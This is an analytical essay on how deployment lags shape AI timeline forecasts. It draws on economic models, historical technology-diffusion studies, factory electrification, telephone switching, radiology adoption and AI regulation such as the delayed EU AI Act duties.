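Real forecasts often don't assume a constant yearly chance. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2040. A commenter calculated that if it hasn't arrived by 2036, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is 23%, since 15 of the remaining 65 percentage points fall in that period. The yearly chance is about 3% before 2036 and about 6% after. If the effects of such AI begin four years after it is developed, the chance that they will have begun by 2040 is 35% instead of 50%.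 A lag of only a few years therefore matters a good deal when the date in question falls in the years that a forecaster thinks most likely.

### Cancelling a gain and offsetting it

A forecaster may carefully consider news that AI is ahead of schedule and still give the same date as before, but that doesn't always mean the deployment lag has cancelled the gain.

Suppose a forecaster expects a transformed economy in 2045 and has never thought about deployment. A run of results that came sooner than she expected persuades her that the capability will arrive in 2040. She then reads about how slowly factories adopted electric motors and adds a five-year lag, which returns her forecast to 2045. The two corrections offset each other, but the early results still mattered, because the lag alone would have moved her forecast to 2050.

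If a capability arrives five years early, the lag cancels the effect on the economy only if it becomes five years longer as a result. The slow adoption of electric motors is a reason to include a lag in any forecast, but it gives no reason to believe that the lag grows when a capability arrives earlier.

A forecaster who already expected the capability in 2040 and a ten-year lag would expect the impact in 2050. The same early results should move his impact forecast to 2045. If he then hears that technologies take a decade to spread and adds another ten years, his forecast becomes 2055. He would have responded to faster AI progress than he expected by moving his forecast five years later.

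In 2021, Matthew Barnett argued that deployment and regulation would delay AI's wide impact. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he cut the regulatory delay he expected from 20 years to between 3 and 10, which by itself would bring the impact date forward by 10 to 17 years. He had also come to think that language models were closer to human-level reasoning than he had believed. He said that ChatGPT had mostly shown him what existing models could already do, so part of his revision reflected his own earlier ignorance rather than faster progress.

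Pass-through includes only the changes in the lag that the earlier capability causes. Putting these numbers into the formula would give a pass-through well over 100%, but it would wrongly include Barnett's change of mind about regulation. He became less confident about the length of the delay "after reflection", and he didn't say that regulators would move faster because AI had come early. His change of mind is a separate correction, even though it appears in the same post.

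Barnett's final median is 2047 for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or in which an event of comparable importance occurs. That median allows for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes, and a 15% chance that his whole approach is wrong. Without those allowances, he would have leaned towards betting on a date before 2039. The eight-year difference combines all three, so it isn't an estimate of the lag between capability and deployment.

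Many forecasts don't model outside events, such as regulation, that might halt AI research. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra's original report didn't try to. If regulation delayed progress by twenty years, the commenter argued, every forecast of this type would look bad in hindsight for omitting one of the most important factors. The commenter had no objection to such a forecast as long as it openly stated that it assumed no such events. A reader can add a regulatory delay to Cotra's date, but adding one to Barnett's 2047 would count the delay twice.

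Rules about where people may use AI add to the lag, while limits on chips postpone the capability itself. In the discussion below *Updating my AI timelines*, one participant estimated that a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would delay AI by only a few months. The tax would halve the computing power that a given budget could buy, but effective computing power, which combines better hardware with better methods, was doubling more than once a year. Another participant thought there was more than a 10% chance of controls severe enough to cut the largest developers' computing power by 99%. Making up a hundredfold loss takes between six and seven doublings, so at one doubling a year the delay would be under seven years. This calculation ignores that researchers with less computing power also discover better methods more slowly.

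### Two published models

Economic models of AI must make an assumption about deployment, which largely determines how much of an earlier capability date reaches the economy in the model. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) studies whether rapid automation could cause a recession by reducing workers' incomes and therefore their spending. In its model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises over time. Firms automate only a fraction of those tasks, and this fraction rises along an S-curve that levels off at 80%. If AI can eventually do 60% of tasks, the midpoint of Chen's range, firms end up automating 48%.

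The midpoint of the adoption S-curve is a calendar date that doesn't move if AI improves faster. Suppose the impact is firms automating 24% of all tasks, half of the final level. If the midpoint is 2045, firms will be automating 40% of what AI can do that year, so they reach 24% if AI can do 60% of tasks. They reach it in 2045 whether AI gained that capability in 2040 or 2035, so pass-through is zero. If the midpoint is 2030, firms will be automating close to the maximum of 80% of what AI can do by 2035, so they reach 24% about as soon as AI can do 30% of tasks. Bringing that capability forward from 2040 to 2035 then brings the impact forward by the full five years.

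So Chen's model behaves much like the grid example, where the impact comes at whichever date is later. The switch from one case to the other is abrupt. If time is measured in years, Chen's value for the speed of adoption takes the curve from 10% to 90% of its final level in 2.2 years. The model also uses the same curve for every task, so if AI learned to do some new kind of legal work ten years after the curve's midpoint, firms would automate 80% of it almost at once.

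A small change to the model would make pass-through 100%. If each task had its own curve, starting when AI became able to do that task, an earlier capability would move the whole curve earlier by the same amount. The choice between the two versions depends on whether firms start to adapt only once AI can do a task, or adapt on their own schedule, in which case a capability that arrives early goes unused until they are ready.

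Chen compares scenarios in which capability grows by 5%, 20% or 40% a year, with the same adoption curve in each. At 5%, workers' share of national income declines gradually. At 20%, it falls substantially within a decade, and total consumption falls by 5% to 12%. At 40%, consumption falls by 15% to 30%. Faster progress therefore has much larger effects by a given date, even with the same adoption curve. One reason is that capability also affects the economy through a feedback in the model, in which lower spending reduces profits and leads firms to replace more workers. The figures depend on assumptions about how strong that feedback is. Chen presents them as a stress test, not a forecast, and in the median simulation with randomly drawn parameters, new kinds of work absorbed the displaced workers.

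In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks and raises output, and some of that output is reinvested. Delays come mainly from the cost of building, because expanding computing power or other equipment quickly is more expensive than expanding it slowly. If a capability comes early, the reward for building data centres and factories does too. Investment responds to this, so the equipment has no fixed date, unlike the grid in 2048.

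That makes a high pass-through more likely, but the model leaves out much of what critics mean by slow deployment. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions for the benefit of the average consumer, without needing a hospital board to agree or a firm to reorganize its departments.

In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner also knows the whole future path of AI in advance, so it can start building power stations years before the capability arrives and have them ready in time. But after a benchmark surprise, firms and governments realize they should have started building earlier. A model with perfect foresight will probably underestimate the lag in that situation, even if it gets construction costs right. In an optional setting that comes closer, investors start out unsure how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of tasks, and revise their beliefs as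 results come in. *GATE* suggests that such uncertainty would discourage investment and slow automation.

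## Why did earlier technologies take decades, and were their lags constant?

*GATE* and Chen's model both assume a speed at which the economy adopts AI. Economists have tried to measure how quickly earlier inventions spread, using records from the past two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. The paper's 2008 draft gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35. The average is higher because some delays were very long.

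Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later. If two countries have the same income but steamship tonnage is growing faster in one, that country must have started more recently. They estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lag was 25 years in the United States and 171 in Nigeria.

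The method gave usable dates for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology. In most of the others, it put adoption more than ten years before the invention. The causes were noisy records, records that began too late, and disruption from civil war or decolonization. The average therefore leaves out some of the places where adoption probably went worst.

These 45 years differ from the deployment lag that matters for AI timelines. The count starts at the invention, when steamboats, for example, were neither reliable nor cheap, so it includes years before the capability date. It ends when a country begins to use the technology, which may be long before its economy changes. The figure also averages over rich and poor countries, while most forecasts about AI concern the richest. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between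 countries for only 18%, so the average is a poor predictor for any one new technology.

### Shorter lags for later inventions

Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology appeared. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

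Shrinking lags support the expectation that AI will have effects soon, but they don't quite support a constant lag. If lags shrink simply because the world gets better at adopting technology over time, a capability that arrives five years early arrives when the world is five years less prepared, and its lag is about 2.2 years longer. Deployment then moves earlier by 57% of the speedup in capability.

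That calculation is probably too pessimistic for a technology with a short lag, because a lag of five years can't keep shrinking by 4.3 years a decade. A proportional trend makes more sense. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the measurements to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. In its data, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented. The table applies that rate to a capability that arrives five years early.

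| Lag if the capability is on time | Extra lag if it is five years early | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.3 years | 54% |
| 20 years | 1.1 years | 77% |
| 10 years | 0.6 years | 89% |
| 5 years | 0.3 years | 94% |

In advanced economies the trend is slower, at 0.7% a year, so the loss would be smaller still.

However, the trend may have arisen because later inventions were easier to install. The internet ran over existing telephone lines, while a railway needed land, rails and bridges. If that explains the trend, the same invention arriving five years earlier would have had the same lag, and pass-through would be 100%. The data can't separate the two explanations, because each technology has only one invention date.

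Japan's circumstances clearly affected how long it took to adopt new technologies. Its lag for steamships was much longer than that of other industrialized countries. After the Meiji restoration of 1867, which began its industrialization, it adopted new technologies about as fast as those countries did, and one steelmaking process five years faster. If someone had invented the steamship ten years earlier, Japan would probably still have waited until after 1867 to adopt it. Pass-through for steamships would therefore have been close to zero in Japan, while it might have been close to 100% in the United States.

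Comin and Hobijn's own theory implies a shorter lag when progress is faster. In their model, a firm adopts a new method once the cost of adopting it has fallen to the value of the profits it will bring, and that cost falls as the world's best methods move further ahead. In steady growth, the wait is proportional to

ln(1 + b) ÷ g

where b stands for the barriers to adoption and g for the rate at which the best methods improve. Doubling g halves the wait, which would put pass-through above 100%. But this result comes from the cost formula they chose, partly because it produces steady growth, and their estimates don't test it.

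### Arriving early and being used a lot

A country may get a technology early but use it very little. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrives from how much it is used, with data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. A late arrival shifts the curve of use over time to the right, while lighter use shifts it down.

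Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries had narrowed over 200 years, while the gap in use had widened. Non-Western countries used the technologies on average 47% as intensively as Western ones. For cars the average country's figure was 27%, and for the much older postal service it was 73%. They calculate that differences in arrival and use together explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Arrival dates mattered most in the nineteenth century and intensity of use in the twentieth.

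So the date a technology arrives seems to have become a worse guide to its economic effect. If the same is true of AI, an early capability could put a chatbot in every office without much change in what the offices produce. Comin and Mestieri treat intensity of use as fixed for each country and technology, so in their model low intensity means a permanently smaller effect, not a delayed one.

Fink and colleagues report that mobile networks have reversed the pattern, with developing countries scoring 135% of the advanced economies' level for fourth-generation (4G) networks. But they measure how many people a network covers, not how much people use it.

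### When did the clock start?

Historical lags depend heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues count solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, which gives an average lag of 56 years. They count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives 37 years. Americans were already driving electric cars around 1900, and starting there would add about seven decades to the lag.

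The two-year lag for 4G starts at the first commercial service, in Norway in 2009. The lags for second- and third-generation networks, eight and seven years, also start at launch. These three are the only technologies in the data from after 1990, a period in which lags appear to shrink by 5.7% a year. That rate mostly shows that telephone companies upgrade their networks quickly once an upgrade is on sale, and is little evidence of how long technologies take to get from the laboratory to widespread use.

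The personal computer has at least four possible starting dates. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, put the breakthrough at the microprocessor in 1971 and the first usable product in 1977. Fink and colleagues use 1973. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, start from the first mass-market machine in 1981 and say that computers took another 20 years to reach most American homes. The lag before computers reached most homes is therefore 20, 24, 28 or 30 years, depending on the starting date.

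Esposito and Zhang try to solve the problem by dating the same stages for each technology.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | no date given |
| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | First personal computers, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| AI | AlexNet (an image-recognition program), 2012 | OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

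By one estimate, the lag from breakthrough to product fell from 14 years for electricity to six for computing and AI, while the lag from product to mass standard stayed at about four years. The argument for early impact needs that second lag to be constant, but the evidence for this is only two cases.

The first conclusion is weak too. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of electric power in factories, records that the engineer Frank Sprague introduced reliable motors in 1885 and that 250 of them were running in American cities by late 1886. If Sprague's motor was the first usable product, electricity took three years, not 14, to get from Edison's power station to a product, and the lag has since doubled. GPT-2 was a research release that few people outside the field used. Counting GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that appeared in 2021, as the first AI product instead gives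 nearly nine years from breakthrough to product and about a year and a half from product to mass standard.

The averages also leave out inventions that failed or that only a few countries ever used, because Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with records from many rich and poor countries. They assume that these represent all technologies of the period. The averages are therefore too optimistic for a new invention, which may never spread. This matters less for AI in general, which hundreds of millions of people already use, than for particular uses, such as AI surgeons.

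Another kind of selection makes recent lags look short. Comin and Hobijn's data stop in 2003, and they date the internet from 1983, so no country in the sample can have an internet lag longer than 20 years, while a steamship lag can be as long as 215 years. Countries that hadn't yet adopted a recent technology are left out of its average, which may explain part of the trend towards shorter lags.

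### From one shaft to many motors

The best-known explanation of a long lag comes from the economic historian Paul David. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the slow effect of computers on productivity with that of electricity in factories. According to a History News Network article about the paper, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

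Devine describes what was happening inside the factories. Owners changed the way they powered their machines in stages:

1. A steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.
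2. From 1883, some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut textile mill, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The layout of the factory stayed the same.
3. In the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"). Managers could now shut down one department while another worked overtime, and they could put related machines close together.
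4. Finally, each machine got its own motor ("unit drive"). Machines could now stand in the order in which the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move materials anywhere in the building.

The fuel saved in the early stages hardly mattered. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. The gains from unit drive were much larger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

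Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and then by 72% in the next ten. The usual explanation attributes much of that jump to the reorganization of factories, though it also had other causes, including changes in the labour market and general economic conditions in the 1920s.

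*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David as attributing the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". A factory that suited steam power was still worth using, so its owner kept it until it wore out.

Devine's figures suggest that this was only part of the reason. Between 1899 and 1909, American manufacturers nearly doubled their capacity for driving machinery, from 9.9 to 18.6 million horsepower, but electric motors supplied only about half of the increase. Even when owners were adding capacity rather than replacing old engines, they chose steam or water power for much of it. In 1891 steam was cheaper than electricity for a plant that needed a lot of power. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, because separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor. Some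 engineers still defended group drive in 1926.

The deployment lag for electric drive in factories may have been closer to twenty years than the usual forty, which run from the first power stations around 1880 to the productivity gains of the 1920s. Electric drive wasn't yet affordable for a large factory in 1880 or even in 1891. If the capability dates from around 1900, the first twenty years were part of the technology's development, not its deployment.

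### Why AT&T kept its operators

Organizational change can take even longer when the new machine does only one job in a complicated system. Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, and some small independent telephone companies were soon using automatic exchanges. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, didn't begin converting its network until 1919 and didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978.

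The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. Operators had once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company had built its other operations around them. Connecting calls by machine affected nearly every other part of the business, so both the company and the switch had to change before they could work together. Even then, automatic switching paid only in larger markets, and AT&T extended it as the equipment improved or an area gained customers.

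An earlier invention would have affected each of these causes of delay differently. If AT&T was waiting for better equipment, faster technical progress would have brought the conversion forward. If it was waiting for a town to grow, the town would have converted in the same year even if Strowger had patented his switch in 1881. Redesigning the company is an intermediate case, because AT&T could have started earlier but had little reason to until the switch was worth having.

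AT&T was also close to a monopoly in much of the country, so it could move slowly without losing many customers. A software company whose rivals adopt AI has less freedom to wait. AT&T's case is a better guide to AI in a public health service or a tax office, where people can't easily go elsewhere.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization also affects the statistics that economists use to date a technology's impact. Productivity is output divided by what goes into producing it, such as hours of work. When a firm spends on new processes, training and reorganization, official statistics include the hours worked but mostly leave out what those hours create, because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

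Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year. The firm assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around a new technology, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker falls 10%, although the firm now also owns a redesign that may be worth more than the lost sales. The next year all 100 employees work in production and sales reach $11 million. Output per worker is now 10% above its original level, and the gain looks sudden because the statistics omit the investment that produced it.

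If every firm reorganizes five years earlier, the dip and the recovery both come five years earlier, so the J-curve by itself is compatible with a constant lag. But faster progress could make the dip deeper. If a tenth of firms are losing 10% of their measured output to reorganization, the economy's output per worker is down 1%. If a sudden advance leads three-tenths of them to reorganize at once, it is down 3%. Someone looking only at national productivity could then conclude that AI was doing nothing, or doing harm, when firms were adopting it faster.

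Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 to study American factories that adopted AI for industrial uses. Adoption reduced productivity and profits in the short run, and older businesses lost the most. Among older factories, roughly a third of the loss came from abandoning structured production management, which suggests that AI disrupted practices that had been working well. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

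That later growth is measured only among firms that survived. Some early adopters may have failed because of the cost of adoption, and the survivors may have had better managers to begin with. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, and an AI system that controls a production line probably requires more reorganization than an assistant that drafts reports.

### Lags that follow the calendar

David's factory example suggests an objection to the argument for early impact. If firms change only when buildings wear out, managers retire and workers learn new skills, progress in AI can't shorten the delay. Whether the delay also grows when AI comes early depends on how evenly the dates of these changes are spread over time.

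Suppose factories last forty years and owners build them at a steady rate, so a fortieth of them need replacing every year. If electric drive becomes worthwhile in 1900 and every new factory uses it, half of all factories will be electric by 1920. If it becomes worthwhile in 1895, half will be electric by 1915. Replacement is just as slow but starts five years earlier, so pass-through is 100%.

The result is different if owners built most of their factories at about the same time. After a building boom in 1880, for example, most factories would need replacing around 1920 whether electric drive became worthwhile in 1895 or 1900. Pass-through is then close to zero, as it is with the fixed date for the electricity grid. Real economies are somewhere between these two cases. American manufacturers' capital more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so they could build many electric factories without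 waiting for the old ones to wear out.

New firms may matter as much as new buildings, since they have no old organization to change. Esposito and Zhang found that by 1998, firms that had first hired employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of American payroll jobs. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms had fallen behind by the early 1980s. New firms seem to have made up some of the loss later, but the estimates for the 1990s are too imprecise to be sure. People start firms every year, just as they put up new buildings, so this turnover would begin earlier if the technology came earlier.

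An earlier invention may bring forward only some of the skills needed to use it. Managers learned most of what they needed to know about electric factories by running them, so they would have learned it sooner if the motor had come sooner. But a shortage of electricians might not have ended sooner if the colleges that trained them expanded on their own schedule. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with suggesting that AI might do some of the work that once required skilled people, such as figuring out how to use a new technology. If it can, firms would wait less for trained staff.

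Replacement dates can also bunch together because of an earlier version of the same technology. A factory owner who had installed group drive in 1905 and expected it to last twenty years had little reason to switch to unit drive before 1925, whether unit drive became worthwhile in 1910 or 1920. If many firms had done the same, faster progress in motors would have had little effect until the mid-1920s. Firms that have just reorganized around one generation of AI may also be reluctant to reorganize again when the next arrives early. How much this matters depends on what they had to change the first time, since a firm that moved walls and machines will wait longer than one that only bought a subscription.

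## Do harder tasks and regulation lengthen the lag?

Firms have mostly adopted AI first where it is cheap to try and mistakes are easy to correct. A programmer who dislikes a suggested line of code deletes it, and an office that regrets buying a chatbot cancels the subscription. A missed tumour or a wrongful arrest is much harder to put right. Critics of the argument for early impact can therefore argue that the lags so far come from the easiest tasks, and that deploying AI in the tasks an economic transformation depends on will take far longer.

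Early evidence could understate the lag. Suppose AI becomes able to do ten tasks in the same year, and firms take two years to deploy it for three of them, eight years for another three, and twenty years for the last four. After four years, firms will be using AI for only three of the tasks, each with a lag of two years. The average lag over all ten is eleven years.

Longer lags for harder or regulated tasks are a good reason to expect late effects, but pass-through falls only if the lag for a given task grows because AI could do that task sooner. Faster progress can make lags appear to grow in this way when they don't. If AI gets from writing code to performing surgery in five years instead of ten, lags will seem to lengthen twice as quickly, even though surgery would have had the same long lag in either case.

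### Three speed limits

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give three main reasons why high-stakes uses of AI spread slowly. One is that a system can often do a task, but not reliably enough to do it alone. They consider this a major barrier even for AI agents that book travel or handle customer service, where mistakes are far less serious than in driving.

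The gap grows with difficulty because longer tasks give a system more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that success rates fall as tasks get longer, and that the 80% success rate commonly used in forecasts is probably too low for unsupervised professional work.

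The gap also grows with the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer saves a firm $10 and a mistake costs it $10, the system saves money on average once it is right more than half the time. If a mistake costs $1,000, the system has to be right about 99% of the time, and if a mistake costs $10,000, about 99.9%.

But unreliability delays the capability date, which is defined as when AI can do the work reliably, and faster AI progress shortens that delay. Cutting error rates from 1% to 0.1% takes a little over three years if they halve every year, and about twenty months if they halve every six months. Narayanan himself lists reliability as a limit on turning AI methods into products, a stage that comes before diffusion.

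The second limit is safety, which depends on the stakes and hardly at all on the difficulty of the task. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this to safety, since it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will meet. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

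Courts may instead have kept their old software because complex models predict reoffending hardly any better than simple ones, in which case the old software isn't a sign of slow deployment. High stakes don't always slow firms down. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Traders had already deployed that software widely, and regulators added circuit breakers afterwards.

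The third limit is the need to learn by use, which doesn't necessarily grow with a task's difficulty or stakes. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, separately in each sector and sometimes in each firm. For example, no model can learn a small office's unusual filing system from the internet, even though the work is neither difficult nor dangerous. Higher stakes affect this limit only by slowing how quickly a firm can expand each trial, as they did with self-driving cars.

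The newsletter AI as Normal Technology concludes that better AI won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. These barriers lower pass-through only if the date they come down doesn't depend on when the capability arrives. The newsletter gives the plausible example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Software able to direct aircraft probably wouldn't be deployed until the same reforms happened, whether it arrived in 2030 or 2035.

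### Radiology

Radiology, the reading of X-rays and other scans, is the most useful regulated case because AI matched specialists' test scores early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a free model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, by the researcher Deena Mousa, describes what happened next.

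The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AI radiology products quickly. Only 25 were on the American market in 2016, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorized 1,094, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

Use has grown more slowly. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of American radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started trying or deploying it reported a high degree of success. In a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, 36% used it daily, according to *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian attitudes to AI in healthcare.

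Meanwhile, demand for radiologists went up. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number practising in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

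It took seven years from CheXNet in 2017 for about half of American radiologists to use any AI. But 2017 is probably too early a date for the capability. A radiology model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans it wasn't trained on. Of the models that reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Most models also look for one condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

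Hospitals can also adopt a tool before it works, so the time to adoption can understate the lag before the tool is useful. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with the software than without it. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, clinics that used it performed 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

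Permission for software to read scans without a doctor has been much harder to get than permission to assist one. Assistive software only has to match tools already on the market, but software that works alone has to recognize and reject any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is allowed to work alone, but only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and only with two sufficiently sharp images. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

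Even without these rules, AI might not have reduced the number of radiologists. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images, though one reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work remotely and do little else. Faster reading also creates demand for more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. American use of medical imaging rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, as many hospitals made the same change, and no radiologists lost their jobs over it. A forecaster who measures the lag until the number of radiologists falls may be waiting for something that AI's ability to read scans won't cause.

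Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release. They write that clinical systems often need three to five more years for approval, integration into hospitals and training after matching human accuracy in research. The two ranges overlap, but the first is measured from a product's release and the second from a research result. Radiology seems to have taken longer than the clinical range, under which AI would have been in widespread use there between 2020 and 2022. If three to five years is right for medicine in general, though, the lag would have to grow to between eight and ten years to cancel a five-year gain in capability.

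AI adoption also varies more within medicine than a single range implies. In *ROECSG report*, 85% of 80 American radiation oncology staff said they used AI, mostly to outline organs and tumours on scans before treatment. *ROECSG report* warns that its participants were already engaged with the subject, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, these hospitals answer to the same regulator as the radiologists. Adoption may be higher in radiation oncology because a clinician can redraw a bad outline before treatment, which makes a serious medical task about as reversible as editing code.

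### Procedures, unwritten rules and queues

Regulation lowers pass-through only if a capability's earlier arrival makes the regulatory delay longer. If a clinical trial and review always take four years, pass-through stays at 100%.

Regulators can appear to be falling behind even when approval takes no longer than before. Mousa notes that a developer who retrains a radiology model needs a new approval, so the models in hospitals trail the best available. Suppose approval takes fourteen months and the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven. Hospitals will then be using models two doublings behind. If the doubling time falls to three and a half months, their models will be four doublings behind, although the delay is still fourteen months.

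Faster AI progress can lengthen the lag when regulators have not yet written the rules. Suppose they need six years to write rules for AI that reads scans on its own, and they start in 2036 because they expect the capability in 2040. They finish in 2042, two years after the capability arrives. If it instead arrives unexpectedly in 2035, they start that year and finish in 2041. The lag grows from two years to six, and patients benefit only one year earlier even though the capability arrived five years earlier, a pass-through of 20%. If regulators never prepare in advance, the lag is six years in both cases and pass-through is 100%. An unexpected arrival therefore lengthens the lag mainly where regulators would otherwise have started early.

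Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to delay developing a route to approval for autonomous AI. The two groups argued that such software wasn't close to being safe enough and that nobody had good criteria for showing that it would work across hospitals. They may well have been right, but if regulators haven't begun to plan a route to approval, a capability that arrives early will have to wait for one.

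The EU's AI Act shows that late rules can also do the opposite. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring and education, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days before that date postponed them. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

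The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late and some countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* thought the original date was practically impossible to meet. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the delay only gives the EU more time and leaves the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

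A missing rule keeps a product off the market if the company needs permission to sell it, but delaying a law that imposes duties from a certain date gives companies longer to sell without them. High-risk systems already on the market when the EU's duties start will be exempt from most of them unless their design changes significantly. This could push pass-through above 100%. Suppose a recruitment system needs three months to reach customers, plus a year of compliance work if the duties apply. If it is ready in January 2028, customers get it in April 2029. If it is ready in January 2027, they get it in April 2027, so developing it one year earlier gets it to customers two years earlier. In practice the effect would be smaller, because companies can start compliance work before a system is finished, and AI developers change their designs often.

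Clear rules can also help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose legal status in the United States was uncertain until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016. Registrations and commercial uses then rose rapidly. For a drone company, the date of the rules probably mattered more than another year of technical progress.

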